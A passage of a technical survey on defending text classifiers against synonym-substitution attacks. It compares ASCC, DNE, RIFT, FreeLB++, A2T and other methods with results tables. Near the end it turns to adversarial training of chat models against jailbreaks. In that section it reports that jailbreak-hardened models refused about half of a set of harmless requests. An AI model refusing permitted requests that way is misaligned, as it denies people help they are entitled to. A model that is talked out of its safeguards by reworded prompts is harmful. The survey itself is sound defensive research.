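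For any positive $\alpha$, every combination of real words is a local peak of the penalised function. Moving a small weight $\varepsilon$ away from a word raises the entropy by about $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, while the loss changes by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the added penalty always exceeds any gain in loss. A typical IMDB review has a huge number of such combinations, and a search that comes close to one tends to stay there. A strong penalty therefore gives up part of the hull's advantage, which was that gradients can search it smoothly. The best $\alpha$ has to balance drifting from real words against getting stuck at these peaks. Its value depends on how steep the loss is in a given network, so the numbers from the toy classifier don't carry over.

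### Results on IMDB

Dong and colleagues also tested a baseline that trains on real word swaps chosen with HotFlip's gradient formula. With an LSTM, it had 72.5% accuracy under the Genetic attack and 66.7% under PWWS, compared with 79.0% and 77.1% for ASCC. The box and the norm ball from the section on hulls both did worse than the swaps.

The HotFlip baseline is the more informative comparison for ASCC, because both methods use the synonym list and search for bad replacements. Real words found with HotFlip's crude linear estimate already provide most of the protection, and more than the box does. ASCC adds 6.5 points under Genetic and 10.4 under PWWS. The standard error of such a difference on 1,000 reviews is about two points, so the random choice of reviews is unlikely to explain either gain.

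PWWS does more damage than Genetic to most of these models, although it is the simpler attack. In these tests, a language model filters out Genetic's candidate words that don't fit the context but does not filter PWWS's, so PWWS has more words to choose from. Both attacks draw on the synonym list that ASCC uses in training, which favours the defence.

The LSTM's clean accuracy fell by 6 points. BERT's fell much further, from 92.2% to 77.5%, but its accuracy under the Genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%. Whether the defense is worth using depends on how often attacks occur. If every attack were as strong as this one, the defended LSTM would make fewer mistakes overall than the undefended one once more than 7% of reviews came from an attacker. For BERT, the threshold is 21%.

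After ASCC training, BERT is also less accurate than the LSTM, both on clean text and under the Genetic attack, even though BERT is the better classifier after ordinary training.

The ten search steps require ten extra forward and backward passes for every batch. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* says that ASCC speeds up the search for adversarial examples but that training still takes much longer than usual. *S-GBT* (2026) makes the same criticism of adversarial training.

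### How strong should the penalty be?

Dong and colleagues found that, with the convolutional network, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 10 increased accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. Raising $\alpha$ to 15 increased accuracy under PWWS further but lowered it under the Genetic attack.

The gain under PWWS is the best evidence that the penalty helps, since everything else in the method stayed the same. It suggests that an unpenalised search often ends at mixtures that do little to prepare the model for real replacements. The decline at 15 fits the idea that a strong penalty traps the search near its starting point, but the experiment didn't measure where the searches ended. Other explanations are possible, such as that training on points very close to words may leave more of the hull uncovered.

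### Is sparsity what separates ASCC from DNE?

Dong and colleagues argue that sparsity is the important difference between the two methods. DNE can start from a sparse mixture if its Dirichlet parameters are small, but its search does not enforce sparsity. ASCC penalises dense mixtures at every step.

This description of the algorithms is correct, but it's less clear how much the difference matters. If the score is close to linear across the hull, DNE's search also ends at a real word, as it did in the toy example, because that is where the loss is highest. The penalty changes where the search ends only if the loss peaks somewhere between the words. The ablation suggests that this happens in a convolutional network, at least with ASCC's search settings.

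The experiments with DNE's Dirichlet parameters give mixed evidence. Zhou and colleagues concluded in 2020 that small values seem preferable because they imitate real replacements better. The table compares sparse starting mixtures (a one-hop parameter of 0.1) with dense ones (1.0), at three ratios of the two-hop to the one-hop parameter. "Filtered Genetic" is the attack with its language-model filter, as in the ASCC experiments.

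| Two-hop ratio | PWWS, sparse | PWWS, dense | Filtered Genetic, sparse | Filtered Genetic, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 76.0 | 80.4 |
| 0.1 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 79.4 |

Sparse mixtures do slightly better under PWWS in every row, and dense mixtures do better under Genetic in two of the three. This resembles ASCC's ablation, in which the strongest penalty helped against PWWS and hurt against Genetic. The resemblance is only suggestive, because most of the differences are small and the largest one under PWWS, 3.6 points, comes with a 3.2-point drop in clean accuracy.

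The published results also don't show that a method needs sparsity throughout the search. In the 2020 experiments, an LSTM trained with DNE had 88.2% clean accuracy, 82.3% under PWWS and 80.5% under the filtered Genetic attack, all higher than ASCC's figures. But the two teams ran separate experiments, and DNE used 16 random copies at test time, which may have interfered with the attacks.

DNE takes three steps and trains on the points from each, while ASCC takes ten and trains only on the final point. DNE compares the output at virtual points with the correct label, and ASCC compares it with the output on the clean text. Because the methods differ in these ways too, a direct test of the sparsity argument would have to add the entropy penalty to DNE and change nothing else.

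### Word vectors that protect another model

ASCC trains the embeddings along with the rest of the model. Dong and colleagues tested whether the embeddings alone provide some of the protection. They froze the word vectors from an ASCC model and trained a new LSTM on top of them without adversarial examples. The new LSTM had 73.4% accuracy under the Genetic attack. With GloVe vectors in place of the ASCC vectors, accuracy was 7.9%.

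The toy classifier shows how ASCC can build robustness into the vectors. Suppose the search has put all the weight on "superb". The clean word "great" has a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.818, and "superb" has a score of 0.7 and a probability of 0.668. For two classes, the gradients of the KL term with respect to the two scores are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial s_{\text{superb}}} = 0.668 - 0.818 = -0.149, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial s_{\text{great}}} = 0.818 \cdot 0.182 \cdot (1.5 - 0.7) = 0.119$$

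Training moves against the gradient, so the KL term raises the score of "superb" and lowers that of "great", as long as the gradient passes through both outputs. The two embeddings move towards each other along the classifier's weight vector. The loss on the clean text pushes the score of "great" back up, with a gradient of magnitude 0.182. The gap between the scores still shrinks if $\beta$ is above $0.182/(0.149 + 0.119)$, or about 0.68.

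In DNE, a joint update shifts a whole group of synonyms in the same direction. ASCC's KL term also pulls the original word and its worst substitute together. After many updates, synonyms differ little in the directions that matter for the task. A new model that uses these vectors then gets nearly the same input before and after a synonym swap, so it can be robust without special training.

This is close to merging synonyms. The frozen vectors do only slightly better under attack than the 71.3% that merging achieved, so they may act as a softer form of merging. The full ASCC model reached 79.0%, which suggests that the layers above the embeddings also contribute some robustness.

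Dong and colleagues propose such vectors as a new class of defence that users could plug into an ordinary model. The test supports this for a new model under the same kind of attack. It doesn't show that vectors trained for film reviews would protect a model for news or sentence pairs, where different distinctions between words matter.

Later work tried to get robust vectors without a search. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022) adds a triplet loss to ordinary training. For each word in a text, this loss reduces the distances to its synonyms and increases the distances to randomly chosen words that aren't synonyms. It applies only to the embedding layer, so it works with any architecture. In BERT it changes the word embeddings but not the position or sentence embeddings. EIBC, the method that shrinks the box around a synonym set, similarly combines attraction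 and repulsion. Unlike these two losses, ASCC's updates depend on where the classifier is weak, because its search picks the mixture of synonyms that most disrupts the classifier's output.

### Why does BERT lose so much accuracy?

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, attribute BERT's poor result to forgetting, since fine-tuning can erase some of what the model learned in pretraining. They argue that adversarial training makes this worse because virtual texts look unlike anything the model saw in pretraining, so the parameters must move further to fit them, and because training takes several times as many updates to converge.

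They measured the distance between the parameters of the pretrained and the fine-tuned model on IMDB. The distance kept growing during adversarial fine-tuning and ended larger when $\beta$ was larger. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since parameters can change a lot without the model losing useful knowledge. The team calls this distance an imperfect measure of what a model has forgotten.

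Their remedy, RIFT (Robust Informative Fine-Tuning), keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and adds a term to ASCC's training loss. The term is a matching exercise. Take $N$ texts with the same label. Let $t_i$ be the frozen model's features for clean text $i$, and $\hat{s}_i$ the trained model's features for the virtual version of the same text. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{g_y(\hat{s}_i,\, t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{g_y(\hat{s}_i,\, t_j)}}$$

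where $g_y$ is a learned measure of similarity for texts with label $y$. The loss is low if $\hat{s}_i$ identifies its own text among the $N$ candidates, which is possible only if the trained model has kept much of the information in the original features. Minimising it raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two sets of features, given the label. The frozen model receives only clean text, because virtual text lies outside what it learned to process.

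All the candidates share a label because the loss also spreads features apart, and doing this across all texts would work against the classifier, which has to group each class together. Spreading features only within a class avoids this conflict. With BERT on IMDB, the restriction modestly raised accuracy under the Genetic attack, from 76.1% to 77.2%.

RIFT also changes the search. Like VAT, it maximises the change in the model's output and doesn't use the correct label. Adversarial examples built from the label can contain traces of it, and a classifier may learn to rely on those traces instead of the text.

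The table shows accuracy under attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews. For comparison, it includes two older methods for reducing forgetting. One penalises distance from the pretrained parameters, and the other, Mixout, randomly resets some parameters to their pretrained values during training.

| Fine-tuning | BERT, Genetic | BERT, PWWS | RoBERTa, Genetic | RoBERTa, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
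| ASCC | 74.8 | 68.3 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| ASCC and distance penalty | 73.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 64.4 |
| ASCC and Mixout | 75.4 | 68.8 | 70.6 | 63.9 |
| RIFT | 77.2 | 70.1 | 73.5 | 66.3 |

RIFT adds 1.8 to 3.2 points to ASCC's robust accuracy. The older remedies help less, and the distance penalty lowers accuracy under the Genetic attack with both models. The results use the weight for RIFT's extra term that gave the best robust accuracy, which slightly overstates the method's benefit. With BERT, the two neighbouring weights gave 76.5% and 76.2% under Genetic, still above plain ASCC.

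On SNLI, RIFT raised accuracy under the Genetic attack from 75.7% to 77.5% with BERT and from 82.6% to 83.5% with RoBERTa. The team suggests RIFT had less to gain here because the attacker has fewer options, with an average of about 1,800 permitted versions of a sentence pair, compared with $6^{108}$ for a film review.

RIFT's effect on BERT's clean accuracy is uncertain, because the paper gives two figures for plain ASCC on IMDB. One table lists 74.6%, and another lists 78.1% for a model with identical results under attack. The lower figure is hard to believe, since the same model scores 74.8% under the Genetic attack, and an attack can't raise accuracy on the same reviews. RIFT scores 78.3%, so it probably improved clean accuracy by 0.2 points rather than 3.7. RoBERTa's clean accuracy rose more, from 80.1% to 84.2%.

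Ordinary BERT's accuracy under the Genetic attack was also much higher here (38.1%) than in the first ASCC paper (16.4%). The models or the attack must have differed in some detail, so the 77.2% for RIFT isn't directly comparable with the earlier 70.2% for ASCC.

Forgetting therefore seems to explain only part of the loss. Even with RIFT, BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB was almost 15 points below the 93.1% it reached with ordinary fine-tuning, and RoBERTa's was more than 10 points below its 94.9%.

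## Does training on virtual examples stop real word substitutions?

Training on virtual examples stops some real word substitutions, but when the defender doesn't have the attacker's synonym list, it stops far fewer than the DNE and ASCC papers suggest. Li and colleagues tested eleven defences on BERT under the same limits, without giving them the attacker's list. The best overall was a version of FreeLB, which kept 40% to 56% accuracy under attack. Undefended BERT kept 5% to 27%, and the two hull methods kept 11% to 42%.

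### The same limits for every defence

Li and colleagues trained BERT with each defence on AG News and IMDB. They measured clean accuracy on the full test sets and robust accuracy on 1,000 random test texts. They used three greedy attacks: TextFooler; TextBugger, whose original design changes both characters and words; and BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from BERT's predictions of which words fit the context.

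Published attacks differ in how much they may change, so the team imposed four limits on all of them:

- An attack may consider at most 50 replacements for each word.
- It may change at most 30% of the words in a news article and 10% of those in a film review. That is 13 words of an average article and 20 of an average review.
- A sentence encoder must give the altered text a cosine similarity of at least 0.84 with the original.
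- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words, which allows about 2,200 for an article and 10,400 for a review.

The team left out the Genetic attack because it was slow and did poorly within the query limit. This affects the comparison with the DNE and ASCC papers, which both relied heavily on that attack.

The table gives accuracies in percent. "Altered text" adds examples from the attacks to the training data, and MixADA also trains on blends of examples. PGD, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT use norm-bounded noise. SAFER and RanMASK average predictions over many copies of a text. SAFER substitutes random synonyms in each copy, and RanMASK hides random words. FreeLB++, the team's own variant of FreeLB, drops the projection onto the norm ball and takes 30 search steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

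| Defence | AG News, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Altered text | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
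| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
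| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ has the highest robust accuracy in five of the six tests and loses no clean accuracy. In the sixth, BERT-Attack on AG News, six other defences do better, including ordinary FreeLB. On IMDB, FreeLB++ leads SAFER by a large margin under TextFooler but by only 1.4 points under BERT-Attack, a difference that could be chance in a test of 1,000 reviews.

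DNE performs about as well as ordinary FreeLB, and ASCC does worse than ordinary FreeLB in five of the six tests. Training on altered text beats ordinary FreeLB under two of the three attacks on AG News but does worse under all three on IMDB. This difference is plausible because a long review has far more altered versions than a short news item, and the training data can include only a few of them. The altered texts also have to come from a particular attack, so this defence uses information about an attack that the others do not.

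The team that ran the comparison also developed the winning method, so the comparison isn't fully neutral. But three of DNE's five authors are on that team, so a bias against DNE is unlikely.

### Does a tuned ball close the gap with the hull?

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM trained on a norm ball kept 20.1% accuracy under the Genetic attack, while one trained on the hull kept 79.0%. In the experiments on BERT, training on the norm ball worked better than training on the hull. Several differences between the experiments could explain the reversal, and the best documented is the size of the noise.

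Li and colleagues varied the radius for PGD and FreeLB on AG News. A radius of 1 gave the same results as no limit.

| Radius | PGD, TextFooler | FreeLB, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 43.6 | 36.1 | 45.1 | 40.0 |
| 1, or no limit | 45.2 | 45.8 | 45.3 | 42.5 |

A larger radius makes both methods much more robust to TextFooler, but it makes only PGD more robust to BERT-Attack. FreeLB does much better than PGD when the noise is very small. With no limit on the radius, the two are within a point of each other under TextFooler, and PGD is ahead under BERT-Attack. Training on every step of the search, as FreeLB does, therefore seems to matter little for robustness once the search can move far enough.

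Without a projection, the number of steps sets the limit. Each step has length $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps the noise has moved at most

$$\lVert \delta_t - \delta_0 \rVert \le t\alpha$$

from its starting point. Clean accuracy was highest with five steps. Robust accuracy was highest with 30 steps for FreeLB++ and ten for PGD, and it fell again with more. The team suggests that a short search explores too little of the embedding space, while a very long one produces examples that no longer resemble the original text.

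The larger noise probably still doesn't reach most synonyms. The team's software library has a default step length of 0.03, according to Wang and Lin. With that value, 30 steps move the embeddings of an entire news article by at most 0.9. If the 13 words an attacker may change share this movement equally, each moves by $0.9/\sqrt{13}$, or 0.25. On IMDB, ten steps allow 0.3 in total and 0.07 for each of 20 words. The noise would cover a real attack only if BERT's embeddings placed the synonyms that close together, which is unlikely. FreeLB++ may therefore work mainly by making the classifier smoother around the text, so its predictions also change more slowly beyond the region it trained on.

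Missing synonyms explain only part of the hull methods' poor results. When Li and colleagues gave DNE and ASCC the attacker's synonym list on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose to 44.9% for DNE and 39.0% for ASCC, still below the 51.5% of FreeLB++. Under TextBugger, DNE reached 42.2% and ASCC 44.2%, compared with 55.9% for FreeLB++.

The architecture may explain some of the rest, since ASCC worked better on the LSTM and convolutional network that Dong and colleagues used than on BERT. The attack limits in the later comparison also favour noise training. An attacker who can change only a tenth of a review's words moves its embeddings less in total than one who can change every word, so a classifier that is smooth over a moderate distance has a better chance of resisting the attack.

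A tuned norm-bounded method therefore more than closes the gap on BERT, under attacks that can change only a limited share of the words. It might not do so for an LSTM under the Genetic attack with a shared synonym list, where the original gap was 59 points and neither team tested FreeLB++.

### Training on real altered texts

Attackers change words, so a defender could train on changed words instead of virtual examples. The main obstacle, according to *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), is that attacks are so slow that earlier work could train only on a limited number of examples generated in advance.

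Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made the attack cheaper. Their method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), first trains the classifier for one ordinary pass through the data and then for three adversarial passes. Before each adversarial pass it does the following:

1. Shuffle the training texts and attack them one by one, using the current model.
2. For each text, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, and rank the words by the sum of the absolute values of their gradients.
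3. Replace words in that order with neighbours from the counter-fitted embeddings. Reject replacements with a different part of speech or ones that change the sentence too much according to DistilBERT, a small version of BERT.
4. Stop once the successful attacks amount to 20% of the training set. Train on these and the original texts, with equal weight on the two losses.

A2T ranks words by gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas TextFooler needs a separate forward pass for every word. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler. Switching only TextFooler's ranking method to gradients cut its time to 8,760 seconds, so most of the speedup comes from the ranking.

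A2T is still much slower than adding noise to embeddings. With 20,000 training reviews, it needed 4,000 successful attacks for each adversarial pass. Its attack succeeds on 42.9% of reviews against ordinary BERT, and at that rate it must attack about 9,300 reviews, which takes more than 15 hours at six seconds each. Averaged over all the training texts, this adds about 75 seconds to a training step with a batch of 32. FreeLB++ instead runs 10 forward and backward passes per batch on IMDB and 30 on AG News.

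Yoo and Qi report attack success rates rather than accuracy under attack, so the table estimates robust accuracy for BERT on IMDB by multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that fail. This assumes that every attack starts from a correctly classified review. BAE takes its replacements from BERT's predictions, and PSO uses a swarm search with a different lexical database. Clean accuracy was 94.0% after ordinary training and 94.5% after A2T.

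| Attack | Success, ordinary | Success, A2T | Estimated robust accuracy, ordinary | Estimated robust accuracy, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own | 42.9 | 12.7 | 54 | 82 |
| PSO | 43.8 | 16.5 | 53 | 79 |
| BAE | 60.5 | 46.7 | 37 | 50 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 66.0 | 14 | 32 |
| PWWS | 87.5 | 70.9 | 12 | 27 |

Training on one attack helps against the others, including PWWS and PSO, which take their synonyms from different sources. The protection is weakest against the most damaging attacks, and it is also weaker on other data. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%, and on Yelp reviews it rose from 55.9% to 57.9%. These figures aren't comparable with those for FreeLB++, because the earlier comparison capped the share of changed words at 10% on IMDB.

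The same experiments show why adversarial examples made to fool one model are a poor test of another. The A2T model correctly classified 94% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled ordinary BERT on IMDB, but when TextFooler attacked the A2T model directly, it succeeded on 66% of reviews.

Yoo and Qi varied the number of adversarial examples from none to the size of the training set, and the model was most robust at 20% of that size. The source of the replacement words mattered more for clean accuracy. The A2T-MLM variant, which takes replacements from a masked language model (one that predicts hidden words), lowered BERT's clean accuracy on all four data sets, including by 2.4 points on SNLI, while ordinary A2T raised it slightly on three of the four.

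Random replacement takes far less computation because it involves no search, so a training step needs only the usual forward and backward pass. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, draw a replacement rate for each text in a batch, choose that share of its words at random, and swap each for a random synonym. The model trains on the altered text in place of the original, and the text gets different replacements the next time it comes up. At test time, the method makes one random set of replacements in the same way before classifying the text.

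In the reported results, random replacement kept accuracy high under PWWS. An LSTM trained this way on IMDB had 87.0% accuracy on clean text and 82.2% under PWWS, compared with 88.8% and 26.3% after ordinary training. Adding PWWS examples equal to 10% of the data gave 87.9% and 29.3%. On AG News, random replacement gave 92.9% and 84.2%. On IMDB, it also beat an earlier defence that merges synonyms, which had 77.3% accuracy under PWWS, although that figure came from the earlier defence's paper.

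However, PWWS is a poor test of this method. The similar random-replacement baseline of Zhou and colleagues did far worse under the Genetic attack, which Wang and Wang did not use. The 82.2% figure might therefore be much lower under an attack that is less affected by noise.

Of the methods in the BERT comparison, SAFER is the most similar to random replacement. It did surprisingly well, with an accuracy on IMDB of 38.5% to 40.0% under the three attacks, second only to FreeLB++. The attacks also needed far more queries against it. TextFooler, for example, needed an average of 1,702, compared with 1,026 against FreeLB++. SAFER's randomness may therefore have hindered the attacks too, even though Li and colleagues averaged the scores instead of counting votes.

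### What if the defender has the wrong synonyms?

The main objection to hull methods is that they train on one list of synonyms and an attacker can use another. A hull built from the wrong words may leave out the attacker's replacements, and then its worst point is no longer guaranteed to be at least as bad as the attacker's worst word. Li and colleagues recommend testing defences without access to the attacker's list.

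To test DNE, Zhou and colleagues trained LSTMs and convolutional networks with the Genetic attack's synonym list, then attacked them with TextFooler, which makes its own list. On average, models trained with DNE were more accurate than models trained on substituted text, by 30.6 percentage points on AG News and 13.4 on IMDB. DNE can therefore beat this baseline even when the attack's synonym list doesn't exactly match the one used in training.

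But the mismatch was mild, because both attacks take their synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings and differ mainly in how they filter them. The 2021 paper reports only the differences in accuracy between the methods, not the accuracies themselves, so the test doesn't show how much protection DNE lost when the lists changed.

The later comparison on BERT measured that loss. The attackers took their synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, while the defenders used ordinary GloVe vectors. The table shows accuracy on AG News with the attackers' synonym list and with the defenders'.

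| Defence | TextFooler, attacker's list | TextFooler, own list | TextBugger, attacker's list | TextBugger, own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

With a different synonym list, DNE loses 14 to 16 points and ASCC loses 7 to 11, though both remain above undefended BERT. SAFER loses as much as DNE, so the problem affects any defence that relies on synonym lists, whether it trains on real words or on points in a convex hull.

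DNE also loses its lead over training on substituted text in this test. Under TextFooler, DNE with its own synonym list scores 28.7%, compared with 38.6% for training on substituted text. The baselines in the two tests are not equivalent, because the substituted texts here came from TextFooler itself, while in Zhou and colleagues' test neither method was trained on TextFooler's examples.

Using GloVe to choose synonyms puts the defenders at a disadvantage. A word's nearest neighbours in GloVe include antonyms, so a hull method may train on a mixture of opposites and give it the original label. Synonym lists from counter-fitted vectors or WordNet would probably overlap more with those of most attackers. However, the antonyms did no visible harm to clean accuracy, which was slightly higher with the GloVe lists for all three defences.

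The overlap between the defender's and attacker's synonym lists is hard to judge. Li and colleagues found that 69.7% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's vocabulary, and that the attacker's list covered 73% of the defender's synonyms for those words. These figures show how much of the defender's training was relevant, but the share of the attacker's synonyms that the defender had covered would be more useful for judging protection.

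### Tests and defences since 2025

Wang and Lin excluded DNE and ASCC from their 2025 benchmark because both need synonym lists prepared in advance. They compared PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT with defences that change how confident a classifier becomes, and ran the attacks on full test sets rather than samples of them.

Their best results came from temperature scaling during training, which divides the class scores by a constant, here 10, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Wang and Lin also propose a variant, TTSO++, in which the divisor depends on how uncertain the prediction is. They report that both versions were consistently more accurate under TextFooler and TextBugger than the other defences. As in the 2021 BERT comparison, the team that ran the benchmark also proposed one of the methods it tested.

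Noise on embeddings helped little in the same tests. On SST-2, PGD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 8.7% and under TextBugger from 28.1% to 34.3%. With the newer DeBERTa, accuracy under TextFooler stayed almost the same (8.6% and 8.7%), and under TextBugger it fell from 39.7% to 38.9%. The attacks ran with their default settings and without the limits of the 2021 comparison, so scores lower than in that comparison don't mean the defences have become weaker.

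The benchmark also doesn't test noise-based training at its best. PGD and FreeLB took five steps of length 0.03, so the noise could move by at most 0.15 and the radius limit of 1 had no effect. In 2021, FreeLB++ reached its best clean accuracy with five steps but its best robust accuracy with 30.

Temperature scaling needs a further check. Like DNE's random copies, it may make attacks that rely on the model's probabilities less effective without removing the harmful replacements. Wang and Lin recognise that badly calibrated models can create this illusion of robustness, and they present temperature scaling as a remedy. An attack that doesn't use the probabilities would test that claim better.

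New defences also try to avoid the synonym list. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* trains the classifier with a penalty on its sensitivity to the embeddings, with no search for bad examples. It computes a matrix $M$ in which $M_{ij}$ is an upper bound on how fast output $i$ can change with input coordinate $j$. For any shift $\delta$ of the embeddings,

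$$\big|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)\big| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

where $F_i$ is output $i$. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the sum of all the entries of $M$.

For the toy classifier with $w = (2, -1)$, the matrix is $(2, 1)$. Replacing "great" with "fine" shifts the embedding by $(-0.4, -0.1)$, so the score can change by at most $0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$. The score actually drops by 0.7, because the effects of the two parts of the shift partly cancel. Although training needs no synonyms, a guarantee for a particular text still requires them, because the bound depends on how far the replacements are from the original words.

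The paper reports 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, about 16.7 points above IBP, and gains of up to 8.8% in robustness over other defences. These results come from the developers' own tests on LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a newer type of sequence model. They don't show how the method would compare with FreeLB++ on BERT.

When a BERT classifier is trained without the attacker's synonym list, FreeLB++ has the strongest results in a shared test, followed by SAFER on IMDB and RanMASK on AG News. DNE and ASCC rank lower, and on AG News they trailed FreeLB++ even with the attacker's list. When small LSTMs and convolutional networks are trained with the attacker's list, hull training leads in tests by its own developers. Temperature scaling may be better than all of these on newer models, but Wang and Lin compared it only with short-step noise and other confidence-based methods.

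### Changes that these methods don't cover

A defence against synonyms may not protect against misspellings. Dong and colleagues exclude misspellings because, they argue, a spelling or grammar checker can detect them. This is reasonable for careless typing errors, but it makes the checker part of the defence, and their experiments don't include one. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) describes TextBugger as mixing character and word changes. In the 2021 comparison, however, TextBugger took its replacements from neighbouring word vectors, so the 55.9% result is not good evidence that FreeLB++ resists misspellings.

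Insertions and deletions fall outside both the ball and the hull, because a perturbation has one vector for each token and so can move tokens but can't add or remove them. The attack CLARE can insert and merge words as well as replace them. *WADBERT* (2026), a system for detecting malicious web requests, includes CLARE in its tests, but none of the comparisons of virtual-example defences above does.

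Tokenisers create a similar difficulty for the hull. A weighted average of two words is simple when each has one embedding, but BERT splits less common words into fragments, so a word with one fragment may have a synonym with three. The two then have no obvious average, and swapping them also changes the position of every later token. A hull method has to leave out such synonyms or represent them some other way, while an attacker can still use them. Noise methods can still perturb the fragments, but small shifts don't imitate a change in the number of fragments.

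Paraphrases can also change word order and sentence structure. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* excludes them on the grounds that paraphrasing attacks typically fail to preserve meaning. It cites works from 2020 and 2022 for this, so the judgement may be outdated. The standard tools are older still. Wang and Lin chose TextFooler and TextBugger partly because the TextAttack library contains only attacks developed before 2021.

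Replacing a single word can also change the meaning of a text, and then a change in the prediction may be correct. Yoo and Qi suspect that this happens often when a masked language model chooses the replacements, because it selects words that fit the context whether or not they are synonyms. Their masked-language-model attack succeeded on 81.5% of IMDB reviews against ordinary RoBERTa and 76.6% against ordinary BERT, although RoBERTa is the more accurate model. They suggest that RoBERTa's prediction more often changes to match the altered review's new meaning, which is counted as a successful attack.

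BERT-Attack chooses replacements in the same way, so the weakest result for FreeLB++ on AG News may be partly due to altered articles whose labels were no longer correct. The similarity threshold of 0.84 was meant to exclude these articles, but it relies on scores from another neural network. Human readers could check the altered articles to separate real errors from justified changes of prediction.

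## Does the method carry over to large language models?

Training on perturbed embeddings can make a chat model resist attacks made of real text, and it takes far less computation than training on the attacks themselves. But rewording a request often still gets past the defence, and in later tests models trained this way refused about half of a set of harmless requests. A separate method, NEFTune, adds random noise to embeddings during training to improve a model's answers, not to block attacks. The 2023 paper on it reported large gains, which later tests reproduced only in part.

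### A safe reply replaces the class label

Unlike a classifier, a large language model writes its reply one token at a time, so the probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful reply anyway. To defend against jailbreaks, developers train the model to give a safe reply to the harmful request.

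The earlier methods assume that a perturbed text keeps its meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this assumption isn't needed for a language model, because the model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt.

Attackers can also go beyond swapping synonyms by adding sentences, translating the request or rewriting it completely. A defender can't draw a convex hull around all of these options, so the methods below return to noise vectors of limited length.

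### Continuous adversarial training step by step

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced a method called CAT. It works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ and a safe reply $y$. In the experiments the safe reply was always "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Look up the embeddings $E(x)$ of the request and add a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each token. Every token has its own limit, $\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2 \le \epsilon$.
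3. Hold the model fixed and take ten steps that make the harmful reply more likely: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta)\big)$.
4. Update the model to make the safe reply more likely and the harmful reply less likely at the perturbed embeddings.
5. In the same batch, train on ordinary requests and their normal answers, without noise. The data contains seven of these for every harmful request.

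With the published weights, the loss is

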